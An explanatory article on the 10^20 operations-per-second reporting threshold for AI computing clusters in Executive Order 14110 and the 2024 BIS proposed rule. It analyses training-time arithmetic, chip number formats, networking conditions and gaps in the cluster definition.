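# The 10^20 operations-per-second reporting threshold for AI computing clusters in US policy

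## What the 2023 executive order required of large computing clusters

The reporting threshold for AI computing clusters in US policy, or cluster threshold, was 10^20 operations per second (a hundred billion billion calculations every second). A computing cluster is a group of machines on a shared network that can work on one task together. Anyone who owned, acquired or was building a cluster that could reach the threshold had to report its existence, location and computing power to the Department of Commerce.

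The threshold comes from section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Biden administration's order on the safety and use of AI. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 and informed Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Section 4.2 also set a separate model threshold of 10^26 operations, which applies to the total computing used to train one model, whereas the cluster threshold applies to how fast a group of machines can compute. A cluster can therefore exceed its threshold for years without anyone using it to train a model that exceeds the model threshold.

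### Rates, totals and hardware

An operation is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers, so working out 3 × 4 + 5 takes two operations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the same convention in the permanent reporting rule that it proposed in the Federal Register (2024). AI training consists largely of this multiply-then-add step, so counting it as one operation would halve every figure.

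A person who does one sum a second works at a rate of one operation per second and completes a total of 3,600 operations in an hour. Two people each working at that rate reach the same total in half an hour. Working out either the rate or the total from the other requires knowing how long the work took.

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly an H100's top speed with 16-bit numbers, needs about 28 hours to perform 10^20 operations. A cluster at the threshold performs that many every second, which takes 100,000 such chips running at full speed. At that rate, the cluster would pass the model threshold of 10^26 total operations in under twelve days.

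In practice it would take longer, because chips spend part of any training run waiting for data from memory or from each other. A cluster's peak performance is its theoretical maximum speed, which is the rated speed of each chip times the number of chips. The share of that peak that a run achieves is its utilization, so a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second that averages 4 × 10^19 during training has a utilization of 40%. The threshold applies to the peak, which an owner can calculate from an equipment list.

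Even a chip's peak speed depends on the number format, including how many bits (binary digits) represent each number. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, and eight bits only 256. Shorter formats are less precise, but a chip can usually process them faster, so the same chip might perform 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8. Integer formats hold whole numbers, while floating-point formats hold an integer and an exponent that scales it, so that 3.25 becomes 13 × 2^-2. Engineers usually quote AI hardware speeds in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, but the order counted integer operations as well. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also preferred "operations per second", because AI training was moving toward lower-precision formats.

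### The duty to report

Section 4.2(a)(ii) covered companies, individuals and any other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster", whether or not they were training AI models. On a plain reading, this included universities as well as cloud companies, and existing clusters as well as those under construction.

The only details that section 4.2(a)(ii) named for the required report were the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Section 4.2(a)(i) required far more from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. These companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), and explain how they protected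 both. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. A cluster owner with no such model did not have to report any of this. Section 4.2(a)(ii) also did not mention the customers who rent a cluster or what they run on it.

Both duties rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the President broad powers to influence domestic industry in the interest of national defense (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Section 705 of the Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *§ 4555. Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President require reports from any person, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Section 705 is a power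 to collect information, so owners had to report their clusters but did not need permission to build them.

### The interim definition

Biden gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the reporting duties. Section 4.2(b) also required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that determined which clusters had to be reported, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". The 10^20 figure applied only until Commerce set its own conditions. Section 4.2(b)(ii) gives no reason for the number. A cluster had to be reported only if it met every part of the definition in that section.

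The order counted machines as one cluster only if they were "physically co-located in a single datacenter". Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" more loosely, for any amount of computing power that works as a single system, even when its parts are far apart. Under the order, a company with two sites 50 kilometres apart, each with a peak of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, would have had nothing to report, because neither site exceeds 10^20 alone, although together they do. The order does not define "datacenter", so it is less clear whether two buildings on one campus would count as one.

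The machines also had to be "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". A 100 Gbit/s link carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, so it can transfer a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights, or 200 gigabytes, in 16 seconds. A 1 Gbit/s home connection would take about 27 minutes. Machines that train one model together have to exchange results repeatedly, and slow links leave their chips idle. The networking condition thus distinguishes a cluster that can train a single large model from a building full of servers that each do their own work.

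"Transitively" means that the connection can run through other machines. If one 400 Gbit/s cable joins machine A to machine B and another joins B to machine C, data can get from A to C through B without a direct cable, so all three belong to the same set and their computing power adds up. If the cable between B and C carried only 50 Gbit/s, C would drop out of the set and its chips would no longer count, while A and B would still count together. Without this word the definition would cover very little, since machines in a large data center mostly connect through switches and few have a direct cable to one another.

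The set's "theoretical maximum computing capacity", meaning the combined peak performance of all its machines, also had to be 10^20 operations per second, in either integer or floating-point arithmetic. Read literally, the wording covers only a cluster at exactly 10^20, because it lacks an "at least". Readers still treated the figure as a minimum. Sastry and colleagues summarized it as more than 10^20, and BIS wrote "greater than" into its proposed rule. The definition doesn't specify a number format, so it is unclear which of a chip's several peak rates to use.

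The definition ends with the words "for training AI", which could describe either what the owner uses the cluster for or what the hardware can do. The difference is large because most AI computing power goes to inference, the running of finished models for users, according to Sastry and colleagues, who cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. If the phrase refers to actual use, a huge site that only serves a chatbot falls outside the definition. But the phrase comes directly after the operations per second, which suggests that it describes capacity, and the same site could then fall inside.

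The Biden administration also used this definition in section 4.2(c), which covered US cloud companies with foreign customers. The Commerce Department was to propose rules requiring these companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could assist malicious hacking. Under an interim test, a model counted only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met the definition. Under section 4.2(b), a large enough cluster was reportable regardless of what was trained on it.

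### Why the government asked about hardware as well as models

BIS explained in the Federal Register in 2024 that, to prepare industry for national defense, the government needed to know how many US companies were developing dual-use foundation models, planned to develop them, or had the hardware to do so. Reports about models alone would miss a company that had the hardware but had announced no plans, even though it could start a large training run at short notice.

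A cluster also exists before any model is trained on it. Before the order, according to Sastry and colleagues, the government typically learned of a new advanced model when the developer announced it publicly. Section 4.2(a)(i) partly addressed this by asking developers for their plans, but it relied on the developer having a plan and disclosing it, while the cluster report depended only on the machines.

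Sastry and colleagues note that Meta, Google and Amazon are big enough to own their computing power, but most AI developers rent it from cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market outside China. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships with cloud companies of this size when the paper came out. In such cases the developer can report on the model, but it is the cloud company that knows the cluster's specifications. Having both reports makes it possible to check whether the cluster could have trained a model of the reported size.

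Hardware is also easier to find and count than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster with 20,000 H100 chips. Nvidia's eight-chip machines draw 10.2 kilowatts each, so the chips and their servers alone need more than 25 megawatts, before networking, storage and cooling. By the same arithmetic, the earlier example's 100,000 chips would need more than 125 megawatts. The paper cites an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that only around 140 data centers had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

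Satellite images show most large data centers but not what is inside them, and most large data centers hold general-purpose servers without a large concentration of AI chips. The definition depends on which chips a site has and how they are connected, which the owner knows.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a register of owners and locations reveals little about what anyone is doing with the chips. They suggest that cloud companies should also verify who their customers are and report very large jobs. They also warn that this information would be a prime target for espionage. The Defense Production Act offers some protection against leaks from within the government. Under section 705, a person who willfully discloses a confidential report faces the same maximum penalties as an owner who willfully refuses to file one.

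## How long a cluster at the threshold needs to train a 10^26-operation model

A cluster at the cluster threshold needs about a month to train a model at the model threshold. The time depends on the total number of operations, the cluster's peak performance and its utilization:

training time = total operations ÷ (peak performance × utilization)

A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second takes 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. At 40% utilization it takes 29 days, and at 30% it takes 39.

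In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) do the reverse calculation, from time to operations, for a single A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. Its peak is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so in a week (604,800 seconds) at full speed it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A cluster at the threshold could do as many in two seconds. The formula works for any number format, as long as the peak is for the format the training run uses.

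### How much of the peak a training run achieves

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that Google reported a utilization of about 46% for PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. At that utilization, a cluster at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in 25 days.

The other published figures are assumptions from experts' own estimates. Clark used 40% for the H100, reasoning that the developer had worked hard to make training efficient. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the role of cloud companies in AI regulation, used 34%, which gives 34 days. Clark also used 60% for the older A100, which would cut the time to 19 days, but called the evidence "anecdata".

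Clark multiplied the estimated cost of a training run by 1.5 to cover bugs, cluster problems and other mishaps. If the extra cost comes from extra hours on the same machines, a 29-day run would take about 43 days.

The total is also slightly uncertain because, as Heim and Koessler point out, there was no standard way to measure the computing power used in training. Developers first train a model on a very large dataset (pre-training) and then refine it, for instance with feedback from people. The order limited the computing power used to train a model but didn't separate these stages. According to Heim and Koessler, refinement in 2024 usually took about 1% as much computing power as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. On a 29-day run, 14% is about four days, so the choice of what to count mattered less than utilization.

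### Smaller clusters and longer runs

The same formula gives the peak performance that a developer needs to finish by a certain date:

peak performance needed = total operations ÷ (training time × utilization)

The table applies it to a model of 10^26 operations. The chip counts are based on a peak of about 990 trillion operations per second for each H100. This is the chip's "dense" 16-bit speed, which excludes the speedup from a feature that skips some zeros.

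| Length of run | Peak needed at 40% utilization | H100s needed at 40% utilization | Peak needed at 30% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9.6 × 10^19 | 97,500 | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| 90 days | 3.2 × 10^19 | 32,500 | 4.3 × 10^19 |
| 180 days | 1.6 × 10^19 | 16,200 | 2.1 × 10^19 |
| 365 days | 7.9 × 10^18 | 8,000 | 1.1 × 10^19 |

At 40% utilization, a cluster at the 10^20 threshold would reach the 10^26-operation model threshold in about 30 days. A cluster a third as large would take about three months, and one a sixth as large about six. Neither of the smaller clusters' owners would have had to report the hardware. The Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s that Sastry and colleagues gave as an example has a peak of about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the cluster threshold, and would need just under five months.

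Renting a smaller cluster for longer need not cost more, because the same work takes the same number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Clark estimated that 10^26 operations take 34.7 million H100-hours in 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip performs twice as fast as 16-bit. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $69 million, or $104 million with the allowance for mishaps. Without the allowance, a developer could rent 50,000 chips for 29 days or about 16,000 chips for 90 days. The larger cluster finishes two months sooner, which may matter a great deal to a company with competitors, but a developer willing to wait can train the same model on a cluster well below the threshold.

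How much this matters depends on how long developers are willing to train. Heim, Fist and colleagues used 90 days in their example of a 10^26-operation run, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, used a quarter of a year. Both figures are assumptions, not records of actual runs. If they are about right, the threshold was roughly three times too high to cover every cluster that could train such a model in a normal length of time.

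### Whether the threshold was too high

Heim and colleagues made this criticism in March 2024, five months after Biden signed the order. They wrote that the threshold was too high to capture every cluster capable of training frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models of the day, but they still thought it would help identify the companies that mattered.

Their own example supports the criticism. In a footnote, they estimated that a cloud customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to reach 10^26 operations. That many H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, which is below the cluster threshold.

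The footnote also overstates the hardware needed. At the 16-bit speed used in the table, 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. They would reach 10^26 in 57 days, and about 38,000 H100s would reach it in 90. The corrected figure widens the gap, since 38,000 H100s have less than two-fifths of the peak performance that triggered a report.

The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) raised the same problem in October 2024 in response to the proposed reporting rule. It noted that a cluster at the threshold could train a 10^26-operation model in 11 days. It suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a more appropriate threshold because that is, to the nearest power of ten, the speed needed to train such a model in one quarter.

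Both calculations assume full utilization. At 40% utilization, a cluster with a peak of 10^19 operations per second would take 289 days. Finishing in 90 days would require a peak of 3.2 × 10^19, which is about three times 10^19 and a third of 10^20. The institute was right that clusters smaller than 10^20 could train such a model, but at a realistic utilization its argument supports a threshold between 10^19 and 10^20 rather than 10^19 itself. The institute made its suggestion only in a footnote and kept the order's definition for the national chip registry it recommended.

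The reply from Heim and colleagues is stronger for identifying companies than for identifying clusters. They observed that the most advanced AI research was happening at or with the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If a company of that size owned a single cluster above the threshold, the Commerce Department would learn its name and could use the Defense Production Act to ask about the rest of its hardware, including any clusters that had not been reported.

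This doesn't help with a company whose largest cluster is below the threshold. The company would have to report a model if it trained one with more than 10^26 operations. But if it had the hardware to train such a model and had not yet shown any intention of doing so, neither duty would apply. This is a weakness, because such companies were one of the government's reasons for asking about hardware.

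A lower threshold would have required more cluster owners to report, including some who would never train a large model. Heim and Koessler describe the same trade-off for model thresholds, where a low limit covers too many models and a high one too few. But cluster owners had far less to report than developers did, so there was less reason to set the cluster threshold high.

### Where the figure came from

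Section 4.2 gives no reason for choosing 10^20. In the Federal Register background to its proposed rule, BIS doesn't link its interest in hardware to a particular speed or length of training run either. BIS kept the 10^20 figure in the proposal, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

Officials may have chosen 10^20 because it allows a 10^26-operation run in about a month, but this is an inference. It fits how experts read the order at the time. Sastry and colleagues described the reporting duty as covering large clusters that could be used for training runs above the model threshold. The order also combined the two numbers in a single test for foreign cloud customers, so its drafters evidently saw them as related.

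But the month could also be a side effect of rounding, if the drafters wanted a power of ten and had only a rough idea of how long training takes. At 40% utilization, a cluster with a peak of 10^19 needs more than nine months to perform 10^26 operations, and one with a peak of 10^21 needs less than three days. Drafters who expected a run to take several weeks, or even a full quarter, could have settled on 10^20.

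Alternatively, officials may have wanted a figure that would apply mostly to future hardware. Sastry and colleagues say that the model threshold was designed to capture future developments, and that no publicly known model exceeded it as of February 2024. Officials may have chosen the cluster threshold on the same principle, as a round number beyond most existing machines. Each explanation is compatible with 10^20, so the arithmetic can't show which is right.

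A register of clusters above the 10^20 threshold would give almost no indication of who could train a biological model covered by the order's lower threshold for such models. Section 4.2(b)(i) set that threshold at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. As the Future of Life Institute pointed out, a cluster running at 10^20 operations per second could perform that many operations in 1,000 seconds. At 40% utilization it would take 42 minutes. A developer could do it in 90 days with 33 H100s, which fit in five of Nvidia's eight-chip machines. According to Sastry and colleagues, at least one biological model appeared to exceed the 10^23 threshold by early 2024.

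### The test for foreign cloud customers

The cluster threshold was also part of the interim test in section 4.2(c)(iii) for training runs by foreign customers of US cloud companies. The Biden administration wanted these companies to report at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, and to collect the same information from foreign companies that resell access to US machines. A run counted only if the model required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster at the threshold.

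A cluster with a peak of 5 × 10^19 operations per second, half the threshold, reaches 10^26 operations in 58 days at 40% utilization. A foreign customer could rent it for two months and train a model above the 10^26-operation threshold without meeting the test for foreign customers. A US company that trained the same model on the same cluster would have had to report it, because the test for US developers in section 4.2(b)(i) depended only on total operations. The rule for foreign customers was thus easier to avoid than the rule for US companies, although it was meant to deal with foreign hackers.

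It was also unclear how the test applied to a customer who rented only part of a large cluster. The test describes the cluster on which the customer trains the model and doesn't mention the customer's share of it. A customer with 30% of the machines in a cluster at the threshold would need about 97 days to reach 10^26 operations. Read literally, the test would include this customer but exclude one who had far more computing power from renting all of a slightly smaller cluster.

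Heim and colleagues suggest a more useful role for a cluster's speed, as a warning sign that a customer may be splitting training between cloud companies to avoid a limit on total operations. If a customer performed 6 × 10^25 operations at each of two companies, the model would exceed the 10^26-operation threshold, but neither company would see a run that did. Each company could, however, see how much computing power the customer had rented at once, so a high speed could alert it even when the total was too low to trigger a report. Section 4.2(c)(iii) instead used speed as an extra condition, which reduced the number of runs to report.

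### What the January 2024 proposal did with the test

On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its proposal for cloud companies, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The models to report were those that could help with malicious activity online and that either met the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or had other "technical parameters of concern". Examples of such activity included finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into revealing information and controlling hacked machines remotely. The definition contained neither 10^26 nor 10^20.

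BIS planned to publish the exact technical conditions later, in interpretive rules that it could update as the technology changed. One possible condition it mentioned was a minimum amount of computing power used in pre-training. That would be a minimum number of total operations, so the final test might have dropped the cluster condition. The proposal left this open, because BIS also asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a model that met the conditions "set out in E.O. 14110", which still included the cluster condition.

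Under the proposed rule, cloud companies would have to report a transaction that "results or could result in" the training of a covered model within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it, so the duty could begin before training did. If BIS chose a limit on total operations, a company could use the time formula to calculate how many operations a contract allowed and decide whether that was enough to train a covered model. Heim and colleagues call this total a theoretical compute budget and explain that cloud companies can calculate it from information they already collect for billing. For example, a 90-day contract for 10,000 H100s allows only about 3 × 10^25 16-bit operations at 40% utilization, so that contract alone could not produce a 10^26-operation model, but one for 40,000 H100s over the same period could.

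The reports would have contained much more than the order's minimum. Besides the customer's name, address and payment details, the cloud company would have had to give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the model of AI chip. The number of chips was not required, but an official could have estimated it from these details. For example, a run of 10^26 operations in 58 days averages 2 × 10^19 operations per second. At 40% utilization, that implies a peak of 5 × 10^19, or about 50,000 H100s. Officials could therefore have learned of clusters below the cluster reporting threshold, though only when a foreign customer used them for a covered model.

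The cloud proposal also carried much heavier penalties than those for failing to report a cluster, because it relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the President powers over foreign transactions during a national emergency. A willful violation could lead to a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, compared with $10,000 and one year under the Defense Production Act. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. If a 10^26-operation run cost $104 million, as Clark estimated, the civil penalty could exceed $200 million.

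## How the count depends on number format, networking and location

A cluster of 100,000 H100s could fall just short of the cluster threshold or reach almost four times that level, depending on which of the chip's peak speeds its owner used, and the order didn't specify one. The order also set a minimum networking speed without specifying where in the network to measure it, and required machines to be in a single "datacenter" without defining the term. Two owners with identical machines could therefore have reached different but defensible conclusions about whether to report them.

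### One chip with several peak speeds

Nvidia advertises the SXM version of the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The NVL version is about 16% slower. According to a footnote in Nvidia's downloadable data sheet, these speeds assume sparsity and are half as high without it.

The sparsity feature lets a chip skip multiplications by zero when two of every four neighbouring weights in a model are zero, which halves the computing time. A model in training rarely has zeros in that pattern, so the speed without sparsity, called the dense speed, is the limit for most training runs.

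The table shows how many H100s it takes to reach 10^20 operations per second under each way of counting. The last two columns give the peak performance of two cluster sizes in multiples of 10^20, so a value below 1 is under the threshold.

| Way of counting | Trillion operations per second per H100 | H100s needed | 100,000 H100s | 24,576 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 990 | 101,000 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
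| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1,979 | 50,500 | 1.98 | 0.49 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 50,500 | 1.98 | 0.49 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,300 | 3.96 | 0.97 |

Both sizes come from real clusters. Elon Musk's xAI activated a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, according to a headline in Converge Digest. If that figure is exact, the cluster was about 1,100 chips short of the threshold at the dense 16-bit speed and far above it on every other count.

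Meta (2024) described two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, a design it was using to train its language model Llama 3. Each cluster falls short of every chip count in the table, missing the lowest by about 700 chips. Meta would therefore not have had to report either one, whichever number format the Commerce Department meant.

The trade publication DatacenterDynamics pointed out in the week Biden signed the order that the government could have meant 64-bit, 32-bit, 16-bit or even 8-bit operations. It thought 16-bit most likely because AI companies usually report their performance that way. It was surely right to doubt 64-bit, a format for scientific simulations. The H100 performs only 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so it would take about 1.5 million chips to reach 10^20.

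The order's wording arguably favors 8-bit over 16-bit. A "theoretical maximum" suggests the highest speed the hardware can reach, and the only integer speed Nvidia lists for the H100 is 8-bit. The words "for training AI" could rule out formats that nobody trains in, but they don't clearly rule out 8-bit. Meta wrote in March 2024 that the H100 opened the possibility of training with 8-bit floating-point numbers, and Clark had estimated the cost of a 10^26-operation run on that basis. An owner who followed the text closely might have used 8-bit with sparsity and arrived at a figure four times as high as the 16-bit figure that industry habit would have produced.

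The counting method also affects the criticism that the threshold was too high. A 90-day run of 10^26 16-bit operations needs 32,500 H100s at 40% utilization. Those chips fall well short of the threshold when counted at their dense 16-bit speed, but they reach 1.3 × 10^20 operations per second when counted at 8 bits with sparsity, and their owner would then have had to report them. A developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization needs only about 16,200 chips, which fall short even on that higher count. The critics were therefore right about 8-bit training under any reading of the order and about 16-bit training under most readings.

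### Oracle's advertised figures

Companies that sell computing power have a reason to advertise the highest figure they can. On 11 September 2024, Oracle (2024) announced that it was taking orders for a cloud cluster of up to 131,072 of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, with a peak of 2.4 zettaFLOPS (2.4 × 10^21 operations per second), or 24 times the threshold. The press release did not give the number format for this figure.

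Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Oracle team up for Zettascale cluster* labelled Oracle's figure of 2.4 × 10^21 operations per second as 4-bit floating-point or 8-bit integer. Divided among 131,072 chips, that is about 18 × 10^15 per chip. Lenovo Press, which publishes specifications for servers that use the B200 version of Blackwell, lists 18 × 10^15 for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, and half that for 8-bit integers with sparsity. Oracle had therefore used the shortest format, 4-bit, and assumed sparsity.

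The same chip performs 2.25 × 10^15 dense 16-bit operations per second. At that rate, Oracle's cluster totals 2.9 × 10^20, an eighth of the advertised figure but still almost three times the threshold. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists the faster Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems at 2.5 × 10^15, which would bring the total to 3.3 × 10^20.

Oracle offered two smaller clusters in the same announcement, one with H100s and one with H200s, which are later versions with more memory. Its figures for both work out to just under 4 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, which is the H100's 8-bit speed with sparsity. The next table gives recalculated figures for all three clusters in multiples of 10^20.

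| Largest cluster on offer | As advertised | 8-bit, dense | 16-bit, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 65,536 H200s | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| 131,072 B200s | 24 | 5.9 | 2.9 |

The number format determines whether the H200 cluster must be reported, but makes no difference for the smallest and largest clusters. Oracle advertised the H200 cluster at more than two and a half times the threshold, but its performance in dense 16-bit arithmetic is a third below the threshold. These clusters were the maximum sizes customers could order, and the announcement doesn't show that anyone had built one.

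The ambiguity also grew with Blackwell. The highest plausible count is four times the lowest on an H100, but eight times on a B200 because that chip adds 4-bit arithmetic. An owner would reach 10^20 with about 5,600 B200s using the highest count, or 44,400 using the lowest. Counting 4-bit operations is harder to defend as a measure of capacity "for training AI", but the order didn't exclude it.

### What the proposed rule changed

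BIS published its proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register on the day of Oracle's announcement. The rule would have replaced the order's interim definition with one that differed in several technical details.

| Detail | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | "without sparsity" |
| One multiply-then-add step | Not mentioned | Two operations |
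| Number format | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location | A single data center | Not mentioned |

Adding the words "without sparsity" ruled out the highest count for every chip. The smallest H100 cluster that could reach the threshold rose from 25,300 chips to 50,500, and Meta's clusters fell from 97% of the threshold to at most 49%. Oracle's Blackwell cluster could no longer count as more than 1.2 × 10^21. The correction was sensible because the threshold was meant to measure training capacity, and few training runs benefit from sparsity.

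The BIS note followed the usual convention of counting each multiply-then-add step as two operations, which stopped owners from halving their totals by counting it as one. A cluster of 150,000 H100s has a dense 16-bit peak of 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second if each step counts as two operations, but only 0.74 × 10^20 if it counts as one. Nvidia's published speeds already count each step as two, so an owner could have used them without adjustment.

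BIS did not specify a number format. Even after both corrections, an owner of 100,000 H100s could calculate either 0.99 × 10^20 or 1.98 × 10^20 operations per second, and Oracle's H200 cluster could fall on either side of the threshold. A phrase such as "in 16-bit arithmetic" would have settled both cases. BIS invited comments on the technical conditions, so it might have added such a phrase before finalizing the rule.

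BIS also gave no reason for the new network speed or for dropping the single-data-center condition. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) called the new cluster threshold higher than the order's because the network speed rose from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. That is true only of the networking condition. Dropping the location condition made the threshold easier to meet, because machines in different buildings could now count together.

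### What the networking condition measured

An AI server typically has more than one kind of connection. Inside an eight-chip H100 server, Nvidia's NVLink connections carry a combined 900 gigabytes per second to and from each chip, or 3,600 Gbit/s in each direction. A back-end network connects the servers and carries the results that chips exchange during training. A separate front-end network handles other traffic, such as reading training data from storage.

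By 2024, 400 Gbit/s was a common speed for back-end links. Meta used 400 Gbit/s links in two clusters, one built with Ethernet and the other with InfiniBand, a rival technology that Nvidia sells. Nvidia assumed the same speed when it projected how fast clusters of 32,768 H100s or B200s could train a model. Oracle gave a combined network speed of 13 million Gbit/s for its 16,384 H100s. That comes to about 800 Gbit/s per chip, which fits a 400 Gbit/s link counted in both directions.

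Front-end networks were slower. Oracle gave each H100 server 100 Gbit/s of front-end bandwidth and planned 200 Gbit/s for H200 servers and 400 Gbit/s for Blackwell servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oracle to offer ‘world's first’ zettascale AI cluster via its public cloud* (2024).

Few data center links run at 300 Gbit/s. Equipment has mostly moved from 100 to 200, then 400, then 800 Gbit/s, so in practice "over 100" meant 200 and above, and "over 300" meant 400 and above. BIS would therefore have released from reporting the systems whose fastest links between machines ran at 200 Gbit/s.

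Many clusters of the older A100s were in this group. In its own comparisons, Nvidia pairs the A100 with HDR InfiniBand, which runs at 200 Gbit/s, and the H100 with the 400 Gbit/s version. But an A100 cluster was unlikely to reach 10^20 operations per second anyway. That would take about 320,000 A100s, counting dense 16-bit operations, and the A100 cluster that Meta used for its earlier Llama models had 16,000.

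The change would have mattered more for large sites that only run finished models for users. A copy of a model can often run on one server or a few, so the owner could fill such a site with H200s and connect them only through a 200 Gbit/s front-end network. That site might have counted as a cluster under the order, if "for training AI" described what the hardware could do, but it would not have counted under the proposed rule. Excluding it makes sense because the slow links would hold back a large training run.

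This distinction was already becoming outdated, because a fixed speed separates training clusters from other sites only until ordinary networks reach it. Oracle planned to run even the front-end network for its Blackwell servers at 400 Gbit/s, so a site with no back-end network could have met the new test.

It was also unclear whether the speed referred to each cable, each chip or each machine. The distinction matters for Meta's clusters. *Meta's H100 clusters* (Lockwood) describes each cluster as eight pods of 3,072 chips. Within a pod, all the chips can use their 400 Gbit/s links at the same time. The connections between pods have a seventh of that capacity, so each chip would get about 57 Gbit/s if every chip sent data to another pod at once.

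If the test applies to each cable, all 24,576 chips belong to one cluster, because a path of fast cables joins them. If it applies to each chip's share of the network, the cluster counts as eight small ones under both the order and the proposed rule. The word "transitively" favors the first reading. So does Meta's report that it was training Llama 3 on its Ethernet cluster without network bottlenecks, since this means the slower connections between pods didn't stop the chips from working as one machine.

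In Meta's early tests, its large clusters achieved from 10% to 90% of the available network speed. Engineers had to change how they assigned jobs and routed data to get consistently above 90%. The network speed on an equipment list is therefore a theoretical maximum, like a chip's peak performance.

### Clusters in more than one building

Under the order's definition (Federal Register, 2023), machines in different data centers could not count as one cluster. Oracle (2025) later announced Zettascale10, a cluster that would connect up to 800,000 Nvidia chips "across multiple data centers". Oracle first deployed the design with OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, and planned to offer it to other customers in the second half of 2026.

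Oracle keeps the buildings within a two-kilometer radius so that data can travel between chips quickly. Light moves through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a signal needs at least 20 microseconds to cross the four-kilometer-wide site. A signal between cities 1,000 kilometers apart would need at least five milliseconds, 250 times as long. Chips that exchange results many times a minute can lose a lot of time to such delays.

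Whether Zettascale10 is in "a single datacenter" depends on whose definition one uses. Oracle writes in *OCI redefines top-level AI performance with Zettascale10 and Acceleron* that such a cluster "lives in many densely packed data centers", but it also calls the Abilene site a data center campus. heise online's *Zettascale10*, a German news report, describes a network of several campuses. The order would have divided the machine into many clusters if a data center is a building, but counted it as only one if a data center is a campus.

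Oracle advertised Zettascale10 at 16 zettaFLOPS, or 20 × 10^15 operations per second for each of its 800,000 chips. heise online explains that this is a 4-bit figure, and the per-chip speed matches the one with sparsity that Lockwood lists for GB200 systems. If Oracle used those chips, the full cluster would have a dense 16-bit peak of 2 × 10^21 operations per second, or 20 times the threshold. heise online calculates that it would reach only 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic, less than a third of the threshold.

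A cluster this large would have been reportable under the order even if each building counted separately. For example, if eight buildings held 100,000 chips each, each building would have a dense 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^20 operations per second. But the Commerce Department would have received details of eight smaller clusters, and the required information would not have shown that they formed a single machine eight times as powerful.

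Dividing a cluster only a few times above the threshold among several data centers could remove the duty to report it. Oracle's 131,072 B200s have a combined dense 16-bit peak of 2.9 × 10^20 operations per second. If they were divided equally among three data centers, each would have 0.98 × 10^20, just below the threshold. Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, with a combined dense 16-bit peak three and a half times the threshold. If it had put them in data centers with 24,576 chips each, it could have avoided reporting any of them.

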